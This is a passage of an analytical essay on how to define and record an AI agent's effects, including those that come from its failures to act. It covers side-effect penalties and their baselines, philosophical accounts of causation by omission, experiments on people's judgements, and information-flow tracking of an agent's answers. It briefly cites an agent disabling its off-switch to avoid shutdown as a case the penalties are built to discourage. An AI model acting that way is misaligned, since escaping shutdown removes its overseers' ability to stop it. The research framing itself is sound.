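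Finding actual causes exactly takes too much computation in complex cases, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic search for them approximately and test the method on three team card games. They also find that when the record leaves the background conditions uncertain, even unlimited computation may not give a good answer.

Whether the company should use Halpern and Pearl's definition depends on what it wants to know. If it is deciding whether to remove the agent from the approval process, the simple comparison gives the right answer for this release, which would have gone out anyway. If the release caused damage and the company wants to find out who approved it, both approvers can truthfully say that they made no difference under the simple comparison.

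### Penalties for side effects

In the late 2010s, researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents with numerical rewards, wanted agents to avoid damage that nobody had thought to forbid. They measured how far the agent moved the world from some baseline and subtracted a penalty from its reward, so they had to choose a baseline.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at step *t* as

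$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *s′* is the baseline state, *d* measures the deviation between them, and β is the weight of the penalty. β has to be low enough to let an agent break eggs for an omelette and high enough to make it walk around a vase instead of breaking it.

For *d*, they propose relative reachability. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) measure how easily the agent could get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, and lower if the journey takes longer or might fail. The measure is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set *S*:

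$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

Suppose a world has four states, in which a file exists or doesn't and a website is up or down. At the baseline, the agent could reach all four. If it permanently deletes the file, it can no longer reach the two states in which the file exists. Ignoring how long it takes to reach each state, the measure is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so they gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

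Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, ..., *R*ₙ, which can be random. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward of type *i* that the agent could collect in the long run if it took action *a* now. With ∅ for the no-op, the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

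$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

and the agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

where λ sets the weight and Scale(*s*) can be the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅). The idea is that breaking something valuable gets in the way of many goals at once, probably including the one the designers should have specified. In small grid worlds, as few as five random reward functions were enough.

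The absolute value means that gains are penalized as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that escapes shutdown *gains* ability to pursue its goals, and a penalty on losses alone would allow the escape.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It works if nothing else changes. Krakovna and colleagues use a conveyor-belt restaurant to show what goes wrong otherwise. A dish of sushi is moving towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. They call this interference, in the everyday sense of meddling.

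The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to meddle. But in another environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for the intact vase at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

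The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done everything it did up to the last step and then done nothing. Each action incurs a penalty only once, so the agent no longer has a reason to put the vase back.

Comparing one step at a time can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and that a reward one step later is worth 0.996 times as much. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Before scaling, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, whereas comparing staying on with being shut down would give a penalty of 250.

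The remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing further. One rollout starts from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and the penalty compares them. In the off-switch example, the agent is still running in one rollout and has shut down in the other.

### Why doing nothing costs nothing

Put the no-op into the penalty of Turner and colleagues:

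$$\text{Penalty}(s,\varnothing) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,\varnothing) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big| = 0$$

The penalty for doing nothing is zero in every state, for any auxiliary rewards and any weight λ. Rollouts don't change this, because both start from the same state. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline also gives zero, because the actual state and the baseline state both result from doing nothing. With the plain inaction baseline, an agent that never acts incurs no penalty, but one that acted earlier can still incur penalties while idle, as the agent did next to the rescued vase.

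Suppose the agent sees on Tuesday that the website's certificate is about to expire. If it does nothing, the site goes down and the agent's penalty is zero. If it renews the certificate, many goals that need a working website become easier to achieve than they would have been, so attainable utility preservation penalizes the renewal. Relative reachability ignores gains, so under that measure the renewal could also have zero penalty. Only the task reward can make renewing worthwhile, and it might not depend on the certificate.

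Turner and colleagues present the zero penalty for inaction as an advantage, and for their purpose it is one. They wanted an agent whose safest option is to do nothing, and an agent penalized for everything it failed to prevent would again intervene to rescue the sushi.

Krakovna later defended the choice in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which she posted as Vika (2020). A reader suggested that killing someone by not acting feels different from merely not acting. She replied that impact measures don't include such judgements. In her view, the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen, and doing nothing is like never having been deployed. If someone dies while the agent is not deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

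For an agent that has taken over someone's job, though, doing nothing and never having been deployed can lead to very different outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues mention both as ways to define inaction, and use the first, the no-op. Suppose an employee renewed the certificate every year until the company gave the task to the agent. If the agent does nothing, the certificate expires, whereas the employee would have renewed it if the agent had never been deployed. The resulting outage therefore counts as an effect of the agent only if inaction is defined as never having been deployed.

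### A door left open

In one example from Vika's post, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes an open door, so the agent has no incentive to close it on the way out, and strangers may walk in.

Suppose the security of the house is scored 10 if the door is shut and 4 if it is open. The penalty for opening the door is |4 − 10| = 6, because the door would otherwise have stayed shut. If the agent then walks away, the penalty for that step is |4 − 4| = 0, because the door would have been open anyway. If the agent instead turns round and closes the door, it receives another penalty of |10 − 4| = 6. That brings its total to 12, twice the total for leaving the house open to strangers.

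The agent opened the door and incurred a penalty for it, so this is not a pure omission. It would be a pure omission if a courier left the door open while the agent was in the house and the agent didn't close it.

| Baseline | Agent opens the door and leaves it open | Courier leaves the door open and the agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 6 at each step while it is open | 6 at each step while it is open |
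| Inaction | 6 at each step while it is open | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 6 once, for opening it | 0 |

The plain inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to clean up after itself, because closing the door ends the penalties. Vika prefers it for this reason, and suggests using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting, by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact. But the inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to clean up after the courier. The starting-state baseline does, but it also gives the agent a reason to interfere with the sushi.

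In Vika's other, more alarming example, a car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, the no-op is to keep going. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and stopping later doesn't reduce that penalty. At the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default, so continuing adds no penalty, while braking would probably add one. An agent that has scheduled a wrong email for noon and notices the mistake at 11:30 would be in the same position.

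### Baselines since then

Some recent work still uses the old baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction and repeats the claim that not acting incurs no penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a penalty modelled on attainable utility and gives it priority over the agent's ordinary task.

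*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prices the risks of agents' actions as an insurer might. Under its definition, an action has a side effect only if it changes the outside world compared with a no-op identified in the contract and the agent can't freely undo the change. Doing nothing therefore never has a side effect. To set the price, the contract also fixes a "safe default" for each action in advance. Otherwise the operator could wait to see the charge and then pick the comparison that made it smallest. A company faces the same temptation after an accident, because it can remove an outage from its agent's record by comparing the week with one in which the agent did nothing.

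Another possible baseline is the agent's usual performance. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) tracks the expected final result *v*ₜ after each step of a coding agent's run, and credits each step with the change *v*ₜ − *v*ₜ₋₁. The credits add up to the actual result minus the result expected at the start.

This works well for finding the step at which a run went wrong, but it would be a poor way to judge neglect, because it assigns less blame to a more negligent agent for the same outage. Suppose the result is 1 if the website stays up and 0 if it doesn't, and the website stays up only if the agent renews the certificate. If the agent renews nine times out of ten, the expected result is 0.9, so the credits in a run with an outage add up to −0.9. If it renews one time in ten, they add up to −0.1.

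Under other baselines, the outage again counts in full. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a form of causal harm by comparison with a decision that led to a harmless outcome. Renewing the certificate would qualify as that decision, but doing nothing would not. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. Under that comparison, the outage counts if the human would have renewed the certificate.

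Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty from attainable utility preservation but let the designer choose a baseline action *a*₀(*s*) for each state. In place of *Q*-values they use scores *q*ᵢ from any set of overseers, such as smaller models:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0(s))\big|$$

The baseline action *a*₀ can be "do nothing" or the action with the lowest known harm. Either way, one action in every state has zero penalty, and the designer decides which. If *a*₀ is "renew" whenever the certificate has less than a week left, renewing has no penalty, and the penalty for doing nothing is the difference between the overseers' scores for the two actions. A company would need to specify a baseline action like this for everything it relies on the agent to do. It would choose "renew the certificate"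 because renewing is the agent's job, so the baseline would reflect a norm rather than a fact about what happens by default.

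## When a failure to act counts as a cause

Philosophers who ask whether a failure to act can cause anything also face the question of what someone was supposed to do. Their usual example is an unwatered houseplant.

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, describes a typical case. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dries up and dies. It would have lived if Barry had watered it, but it would also have lived if Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, had watered it. The plant's death therefore depends counterfactually on both failures, and on everyone else's failure to water it. Yet most people would say that Barry's failure caused the death and that Carlos's did not.

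If counterfactual dependence is enough for causation, there is no limit to the number of omissions that are causes. For example, Beebee's not shooting her friend would be a cause of the friend's drinking coffee in Mexico City (Beebee 2004).

The website's outage has the same problem. The site would have stayed up if the agent, the manager or any of the engineers had renewed the certificate. The agent's own omissions are unlimited too. Suppose a burglar gets into a customer's house through an open window. The agent could have prevented the burglary by emailing the customer a timely reminder to close it.

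McGrath presents this as a dilemma: either omissions never cause anything, or they cause far more than common sense allows.

### Denying that omissions are causes

Beebee holds that omissions are never causes, because causation is a relation between events and a failure to water a plant is not an event. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the legal philosopher Michael Moore also rejects causation by omission. On this view, if a neighbour's unwatered flowers die in hot weather, the weather can be a cause of their death but the neighbour's negligence can't.

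The philosopher David Lewis thought that stating such a view is enough to refute it, because it implies that a void can't kill anyone. Beebee makes the view easier to accept by distinguishing causes from explanations. To explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and that information can include what the history lacks. So it can be true that the plant died because Barry didn't water it, even though his failure didn't cause its death. Beebee thinks people call omissions causes because they don't make this distinction.

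McGrath objects that the plant's history contains no watering by Carlos either, so his failure to water it should explain the death equally well. If people confuse explanations with causes, they should say that Carlos killed the plant, and they don't. Beebee answers that people pick out the absences that matter for an explanation. But they do this by asking what normally happens and what someone ought to have done, so we still need a rule about norms to distinguish Barry from Carlos.

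Philosophers also disagree about whether the case for Beebee's view is strong enough to justify contradicting common sense. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* considers and rejects several arguments for views like hers, including the argument that they give a simpler account of what exists.

Beebee's view might change only the heading of a list of an agent's effects. If a company asks why its site went down, "because the agent didn't renew the certificate" would be a satisfactory answer, and Beebee can accept it.

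Dowe and Hall give omissions a secondary status. Dowe calls them quasi-causes, and Hall treats them as cases of dependence without production. Both views can accept that nothing passed from Barry to the plant and still hold that his failure mattered. But a secondary category also needs a limit, and Beebee notes that Dowe's definition lets in too many absences, just as Lewis's does. Carlos's failure would then be a quasi-cause of the plant's death, and the agent's silence would be a quasi-cause of the burglary.

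### Accepting all of them

Lewis and Schaffer count omissions as genuine causes. Schaffer's example of a gun suggests why. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, the part that holds back the spring, and the sear's absence lets the spring fire the gun. Anyone who says that absences never cause anything has to explain how pulling the trigger causes the shot.

Lewis accepts that this makes Carlos's failure a cause too. He thinks the ordinary rules of conversation explain why we are reluctant to say so. A true statement can be irrelevant, misleading or already known, and there is rarely any point in mentioning that a stranger in Australia didn't water a plant.

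McGrath replies that this explains why people don't mention Carlos's failure to water the plant, but not why they deny that it caused the plant's death. If someone asked Alice whether it did, she would say no, and she would believe it. It wouldn't help to tell her that the plant would have lived if Carlos had watered it, because she already knows that. She is more likely to conclude that dependence isn't enough for causation. By contrast, McGrath says, people may at first deny that Caesar's birth was a cause of his death, but they tend to agree once someone shows them the chain of events between the two.

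Nobody could write down every harm that an agent with an email account might have prevented, so an engineer can't record every dependence and filter the list later. The filter has to be chosen before recording starts. Lewis's view might still appeal to an engineer, because it separates the facts about dependence from the question of which ones are worth reporting.

### Counting only breaches of a norm

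McGrath's own proposal is that an omission is a cause only if the missing action was, in some sense, supposed to happen. She reaches it by rejecting several simpler rules:

| An omission is a cause if the missing action... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| would have prevented the outcome | Carlos's watering would have saved the plant, but his failure isn't a cause. |
| was the likeliest thing to prevent it | Larry promises to water plants because he likes to see them die. A passing neighbour was likelier to save this one, but Larry's failure is still a cause. |
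| was someone's moral duty | An alarm clock doesn't ring and makes its owner late. Clocks have no duties, but the silence is a cause. |
| was reasonable to expect on the evidence | Larry plants false evidence that Iris will water the plant. Iris's failure isn't a cause. |

McGrath replaces these with a broad idea of what is normal. It is normal for people to keep promises, for alarm clocks to ring at the set time and for hearts to pump blood. Something can be normal without being frequent. It is normal for tadpoles to become frogs, although most get eaten first. On her account, an omission causes an event if the missing action would have prevented the event and would have been a normal way to prevent it, by some standard that applies to the situation. Barry's promise sets such a standard, but nothing sets one for Carlos. She adds a clause for longer chains, so that Barry's failure also causes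 the death of a bug that fed on the plant.

Beebee agrees that a similar rule fits the way people talk about causes, but objects that causation itself shouldn't depend on human norms. Under such a rule, two people with different views of what a drug company should have foreseen would disagree about whether its failure to warn patients caused their side effects, and neither would be wrong about anything other than those standards. McGrath replies that some standards don't come from people. If the rains normally come in April, their absence can kill plants whether or not anyone is there to expect them.

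This reply doesn't help when standards conflict, as they often do. In McGrath's example, a lobster in a fishmonger's tank is where it should be by the shop's standards but not by biology's. She requires only one standard under which the missing action would have been normal, so a busy agent's omissions very easily count as causes. If one policy requires an answer to every customer within an hour and another requires the manager's approval first, the agent omits something it was supposed to do whenever the manager is out.

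*Absence and Abnormality* argues that norm-based accounts also fail for mechanisms that work by double prevention. The gun could serve as a counterexample. Guns are supposed to fire when someone pulls the trigger, so the sear's failure to hold the spring breaches no norm. Similarly, every email the company's scheduler sends in the ordinary way goes out because nobody has put a hold on it, though usually nobody was supposed to.

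### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock add a requirement to the Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause so that it can give the same result as each of these positions, without choosing between them.

In their example, a homeowner is on holiday, the weather is hot, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. Let *H* be 1 if the weather is hot, *W* be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers and *D* be 1 if the flowers die. Then

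$$D = H \times (1 - W)$$

We can write each possible world as (*H*, *W*, *D*). The actual world is (1, 0, 1). Cooler weather would have led to (0, 0, 0), and watering would have led to (1, 1, 0), so the flowers' death depends on both the weather and the neighbour. Halpern and Hitchcock use the term "witness" for an altered world that reveals a dependence.

They then add a normality ordering, which ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. The notation *s* ⪰ *s′* means that world *s* is at least as normal as world *s′*, *s* ≻ *s′* means that it is strictly more normal, and *s* ≡ *s′* means that the two are equally normal. Some pairs of worlds may not be comparable. Something now counts as a cause only if it has a witness at least as normal as the actual world. If several things qualify, the one with the most normal witness is the best cause.

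| Position | Ordering | Verdict on the neighbour's omission |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) | Not a cause |
| Omissions have a secondary status | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | A cause, but a worse one than the weather |
| All omissions on which the outcome depends are causes | (0, 0, 0) ≡ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | As good a cause as the weather |
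| Only breaches of a norm count | (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) if the neighbour had promised, but not if nobody had reason to expect her help | A cause only if she was supposed to water the flowers |

Someone who says omissions are never causes always treats not acting as more normal than acting. The world in which the neighbour waters the flowers is then less normal than the actual one, so it can't serve as a witness.

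The ordering does little to settle the dispute, because people who disagree about the neighbour will rank the worlds differently, and the definition doesn't determine which ranking is right. Halpern and Hitchcock say they want a framework in which people can express different views. They don't think this makes causation subjective, because the equation describes an objective pattern that anyone could test by watering the flowers. On their view, norms enter only when we pick out actual causes, which we do largely to assign responsibility.

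Still, everyone in the dispute can accept the same equation, so more reruns won't resolve the disagreement about the outage, just as they won't settle the choice of baseline. The ordering also needs to be justified. Halpern and Hitchcock say that a lawyer who relied on one would have to argue for it, and a company could reasonably ask the same of an engineer who calls inaction normal for an agent that has taken over someone's job.

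Their framework also requires us to identify the norm before we judge the cause. They point out that a norm like "don't cause problems" is no use, because we can't tell whether someone has broken it until we know what they caused. For the same reason, if the agent's only instruction is "don't cause outages", it can't help us decide whether failing to renew the certificate caused the outage. An instruction like "renew the certificate when it has less than a week left" can help, because we can tell whether the agent broke it without first knowing what caused the outage.

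### How people judge omissions

*Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) reports experiments on whether people's judgements follow norms in the way McGrath suggests. One used an invented game called Bash Ball, in which Runners try to enter the other team's zone while that team's Bashers throw balls at them. Zach, a Basher, doesn't tell his teammate Harmon where the opposing Basher is, and Harmon gets hit and is out.

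The analysis covered 58 people. Half had read that Bashers may talk to their own Runners, and half that they may not. Of the 29 who read that talking was allowed, 21 agreed that Zach's silence caused Harmon to get out, compared with 7 of the 29 who read that it was forbidden.

Henne and colleagues say that the outcome depends on Zach's silence equally in both versions, so the rule must explain the difference. This seems right in theory, but some readers may have assumed that an illegal warning would have had other consequences, such as a penalty.

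Another of their experiments avoids this worry. A machine breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate put oil in it. Oiling it is Janet's job in both versions of the story, but Kate is her backup in only one of them. The table gives the share of people who agreed that each omission caused the breakdown:

| | Kate is the backup (37 people) | Kate has no such duty (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Janet's omission | 95% | 96% |
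| Kate's omission | 92% | 21% |

People were almost as willing to blame the breakdown on Janet when Kate had also failed. So if the company makes an engineer the agent's backup for renewing certificates, and neither of them renews a certificate, people will probably see both failures as causes of the outage.

Beebee already accepts that people's judgements follow norms but claims those judgements are mistaken, so these experiments don't refute her. Henne and colleagues reply that how people use the word "cause" partly determines what causation is.

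Henne and colleagues also tested Beebee's claim that people confuse causes with explanations. They gave 148 students three puzzles that measure whether someone stops to think before answering. They then asked some of the students whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown, and the others whether the machine broke down because of it. On a 14-point scale, the average answers were 10.73 and 10.63, and students who did better on the puzzles were no less willing to call the omission a cause. Henne and colleagues think this counts against Beebee, though they admit it is a negative result. The evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because people who confuse causes with explanations would also give nearly identical answers to the two questions.

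Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a harder case, in which the homeowner asks a neighbour whom everyone knows to be unreliable. They suspect that people would find her no less blameworthy, but might be less inclined to call her omission a cause, because the homeowner chose a bad person for the job. Beebee, by contrast, thinks that if an owner ignores his dog's eye infection until the dog goes blind, we would call his neglect a cause even if we knew that he never looked after the dog properly. A company that puts an agent with a poor record in charge of certificates should probably expect some of the blame for an outage, but it would be strange if that poor record took the outage off the agent's own list of effects.

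### The hero who holds her breath

Each of these positions assumes that we can tell an omission from an act. Halpern and Hitchcock question this with the example of an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath, which could count as an act or as a mere failure to breathe.

If we treat not acting as always more normal than acting, whether the hero saved herself from the gas depends on how we describe what she did. Suppose we use a variable for breathing, which is normally 0. In the actual world she doesn't breathe, so its value is normal. The witness, in which she breathes and dies, is less normal, so not breathing isn't a cause of her survival. Now suppose we instead use a variable for holding her breath, which is also normally 0 but is 1 in the actual world. The witness, in which she doesn't hold her breath, is more normal than the actual world, so holding her breath is a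 cause of her survival.

*Actual causation in CP-logic* (Vennekens, 2011) discusses a formal language in which the choice of variable determines what needs a cause. Every variable starts out false and becomes true only if something causes it to. A detective would use a variable called "dead", because he wants to know why the victim died, not why the victim was ever alive. With a variable called "alive", death would be the default and would need no cause.

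A log of the company's certificates could have the same problem. If the log has a field called `expired` that starts out false, someone will want to know what made it true. If the field is called `valid` instead, the renewal seems to need a cause, and an expired certificate seems normal. The label on the release depended on the programmer's choice of default in the same way.

### Refusing, waiting and stopping

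In a small grid world, the designer defines doing nothing by including a no-op in the list of actions. Doing nothing is harder to define for an agent that uses tools and answers in words.

When the agent refuses a release, it acts in one sense, since it produces the word "no" and a script reads it, but it also fails to approve the release. One of McGrath's other examples shows that acting doesn't always mean making something happen. A woman has a heart attack in hospital, and a doctor is on his way to restart her heart. Her husband signs a form that tells the doctor not to, and she dies. Signing the form is an act, but McGrath says the husband *allows* his wife to die and doesn't make her die. An agent's refusal could work the same way if it stops an engineer from repairing a server that is already failing.

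An agent can have effects by waiting, even though waiting looks more like doing nothing. If it waits for an hour while it has a shared file locked, it keeps everyone else from changing the file, much as the hero keeps out the gas by holding her breath. The effects of waiting also depend on the surrounding programs. If a script treats ten minutes of silence as approval, an agent that waits eleven minutes has approved the request.

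Stopping a routine task may leave no trace. Suppose the agent has backed up the customer records every night for three months, though nobody asked it to, and then stops. A week later a disk fails. In a similar case from McGrath, a man hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant, forgets once, and the plant dies. She counts his failure as a cause because his own habit had set a standard. By the same reasoning, the agent's failure to back up the records is a cause of their loss.

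But Beebee shows that a habit can be hard to interpret. Her character Flora waters a neighbour's orchids every day as a favour. Suppose Flora often takes on such favours and always drops them after about a month. If she stops watering the orchids after thirty days, it is unclear whether stopping is abnormal. The same question would arise for an agent that takes on extra tasks and drops them.

If the agent had instead cancelled a scheduled backup, the cancellation would appear in the log. The company would have lost the same records, so it would be odd to list the loss among the agent's effects in one case but not the other.

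We can avoid the problem by asking, in each case, which missing action to compare with what happened, rather than whether the agent acted or did nothing. The agent omits something at every step, because there are always available actions it doesn't take. When it says "no", it refuses and also omits to approve. It omits to renew the certificate whether it waits or spends the afternoon answering emails, so we can't identify the relevant omission just by checking whether it chose the no-op.

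### What a record of omissions would need

In *The Absent Relata Problem*, Botterill and Lavelle reject the accounts of Beebee, Dowe and Schaffer and recommend starting from contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing happened *rather than* another. A company can do this without deciding whether omissions are causes. For example, it can explain that the site went down rather than staying up because the agent left the certificate alone rather than renewing it.

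Lawyers face a similar choice. In *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, Stark (2025) responds to Andrew Simester's view that omissions can be causes by asking for a fuller explanation of why the law should treat them as causes instead of as a separate ground for holding people responsible. Either approach would require establishing what the person could have done and was supposed to do.

A company can't log every omission, but it can keep the information needed to identify the important ones. It would have to record which actions the agent could take at each step. That record would have to cover permissions and service status as well as tools, because an agent with a tool for renewing certificates still can't renew one if it lacks permission to run the tool or the renewal service is down. A general tool like `run_command` has too many possible uses to list, so the company would have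 to name the ones it cares about.

It would also have to record what the agent knew. Beebee reports the legal scholar Jane Stapleton's example of a drug with a side effect that nobody could have foreseen. Stapleton thinks it would be silly to say that the manufacturer's failure to warn people caused their injuries, but the failure would be a cause if the manufacturer knew of the risk or should have discovered it. The company could save everything the agent had read by the time of the omission, along with any sources the agent was supposed to check. That would show what information the agent had, but not whether the agent took it into account.

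Finally, the company would have to record what it expected of the agent, and do so in advance. An expectation that someone writes down after the outage might only reflect whom they want to blame. Here is what the company might have on file about the certificate:

| Information | Record for the missed renewal |
|---|---|
| What the agent could do | Run `renew_certificate`, with permission and a working connection, at any time from Monday until the certificate expired on Wednesday |
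| What it knew | It read a notice with the expiry date on Tuesday morning |
| What the company expected | Renewal when less than a week remains, with the engineer on duty as backup, under a policy from March |

With this information, the company can compare the outage with a week in which the agent renews the certificate, and cite the policy to justify the comparison. It can make the same comparison for the engineer if it also has a record of what the engineer knew. The company doesn't list the burglary among the agent's effects, because no policy required the agent to remind customers to close their windows.

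## One run of an agent counted by six rules

Once the company has recorded what it expected of the agent, it can list the effects of a run in several ways, and the lists differ even for a short script.

Suppose the agent supplies a report `r` and two yes-or-no answers, `approve` and `renew`. The company's system then runs these lines:

```
log := r
version := 7
if approve then version := 8
cert := expired
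if renew then cert := valid
if approve then banner := OK else banner := OK
cache := full
if version = 8 then cache := cleared
if cert = expired then site := down else site := up
backup := disk
```

`version` is the website's software version, `banner` is a status message for staff, and `cache` holds copies of web pages. The certificate has already lapsed, so the site will stay down unless the agent renews it.

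In the actual run, the agent reports "all fine", approves the update and doesn't renew the certificate. We can compare this with a run in which the agent does nothing, which here means an empty report, no approval and no renewal. We can also compare it with what the company expected the agent to do, which was only to renew the certificate.

| Variable | Actual run | Agent does nothing | Agent only renews |
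|---|---|---|---|
| `log` | "all fine" | empty | empty |
| `version` | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| `cert` | expired | expired | valid |
| `banner` | OK | OK | OK |
| `cache` | cleared | full | full |
| `site` | down | down | up |
| `backup` | disk | disk | disk |

Three of the six rules propagate labels. The explicit-flow rule propagates them through copied and computed values, the executed-branches rule adds the program-counter label, and the all-branches rule also labels any variable a skipped branch could have written. The other three rules compare final values. The first counts a variable if its final value differs from what it would have been had the agent done nothing, the second if it differs from what it would have been under expected conduct, and the third if any combination of answers available to the agent would have changed it.

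| Variable | Explicit flow | Executed branches | All branches | Doing nothing | Expected conduct | Some available action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `log` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `version` | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `cert` | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| `banner` | – | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| `cache` | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `site` | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
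| `backup` | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

### What the labels follow

Explicit flow labels only the log, because the report is the only thing the system copied from the agent. The approval changed `version`, but the system wrote the constant 8, which has no label.

Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, in *We are Family*, define what different trackers protect by reducing a program to the part that they assume an attacker can see. They write about secrets, but if we put the agent's answers in place of the secret, the same reductions show what each list means. For explicit flow, the reduction keeps the assignments that ran and drops every condition:

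```
log := r
version := 7
version := 8
cert := expired
banner := OK
cache := full
cache := cleared
site := down
backup := disk
```

If we change the agent's answers and run these lines again, only `log` can change. The explicit-flow list therefore shows where the agent's content went. Some current defences for agents track only explicit flows. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the confidentiality guarantee of one such system, FIDES, does not account for control flow that depends on data.

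Under the executed-branches rule, the reduction keeps the conditions but empties the branches that didn't run. If we then change `approve` to 0, `version` stays at 7, the cache stays full, and no statement writes `banner`. The rule labels these three variables and the log. They are the variables that the system wrote because of the agent's answers or using the agent's content.

As with the release scripts, this list depends on which default the programmer chose. If the system started with `version := 8` and changed it to 7 when the agent refused, an approval would leave `version`, and therefore `cache`, unlabelled. The count would fall from 4 to 2, although every variable would end with the same value as before.

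That change doesn't affect the all-branches rule, which labels `cert` because the skipped branch could have written it. The condition on `cert` then passes the label to `site`. A company with only an explicit-flow tracker could still get these labels by rewriting its programs as Balliu and colleagues do, adding artificial data dependences so that the tracker also catches implicit flows.

The all-branches list contains the six variables that the agent might have influenced, judging from the program's text, but the agent could have changed only five.

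### A banner that never changes

The extra variable is the banner. The agent's approval decides which of two statements writes it, so both rules that follow conditions label it. But both statements write "OK", so the banner is the same in every run and none of the comparisons counts it.

Balliu and colleagues suggest that programmers are unlikely to write code like this and could fix it if they did. In our example, moving `banner := OK` out of the conditional would remove the label. A similar fix wouldn't work for the complaints that all go to Dana this week, because next week's rota may name two different people.

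Running the system again avoids this problem. *LDX* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues) describes a tool that runs two copies of a program side by side, changes chosen inputs in one, and compares what reaches the sinks. Where possible, the altered copy reuses the results of the original's system calls, so that a difference in timing or outside data isn't mistaken for an effect. Across 22 programs, the tool found 340 sinks that depended on the changed inputs, while two trackers that follow only explicit flows found 107 and 68 of them.

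*Ghost in the Agent* uses a similar comparison to find what influenced an agent. It replaces a source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still make the same tool call.

Kwon and colleagues' tool changes all the chosen inputs at once, which can hide a dependence. Suppose our system also alerted an engineer whenever `approve` and `renew` were equal. In the actual run, the agent approved the update but did not renew the certificate, so the two values differ. They still differ when both are reversed, so the engineer gets no alert in either run. But if the agent had also renewed the certificate, the engineer would have received one. We would have to try more combinations to find this dependence.

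### An outage that comes and goes

The certificate and the site drop off the list when we compare the run with one in which the agent does nothing (the inaction baseline). The agent doesn't renew the certificate in either run, so the omission has the same consequences in both. The list now contains what the agent changed by acting. The stepwise version of the baseline that Krakovna and colleagues describe would give the same list, because the agent gives all its answers at once here.

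Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing can be an unsafe baseline for tasks that need continuous control, such as driving. They suggest that experts could design a safe policy instead, though this can be slow and isn't always feasible.

If we use expected conduct as the baseline, the outage returns to the list. The list now contains the differences between the actual result and what would have happened if the agent had done what the company expected. It also includes the log, the version and the cache, which aren't failures by the agent. They are listed because the company expected a renewal and nothing else. If the company had also expected the same report and the approval, only `cert` and `site` would remain.

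*AUDITA* separates failures from their results by reporting which duties applied, which of them the agent breached, whether the breach made a difference, and how large the loss was. If a broken server would have kept the site down anyway, the missed renewal would still be a breach, but it would have made no difference to the outage.

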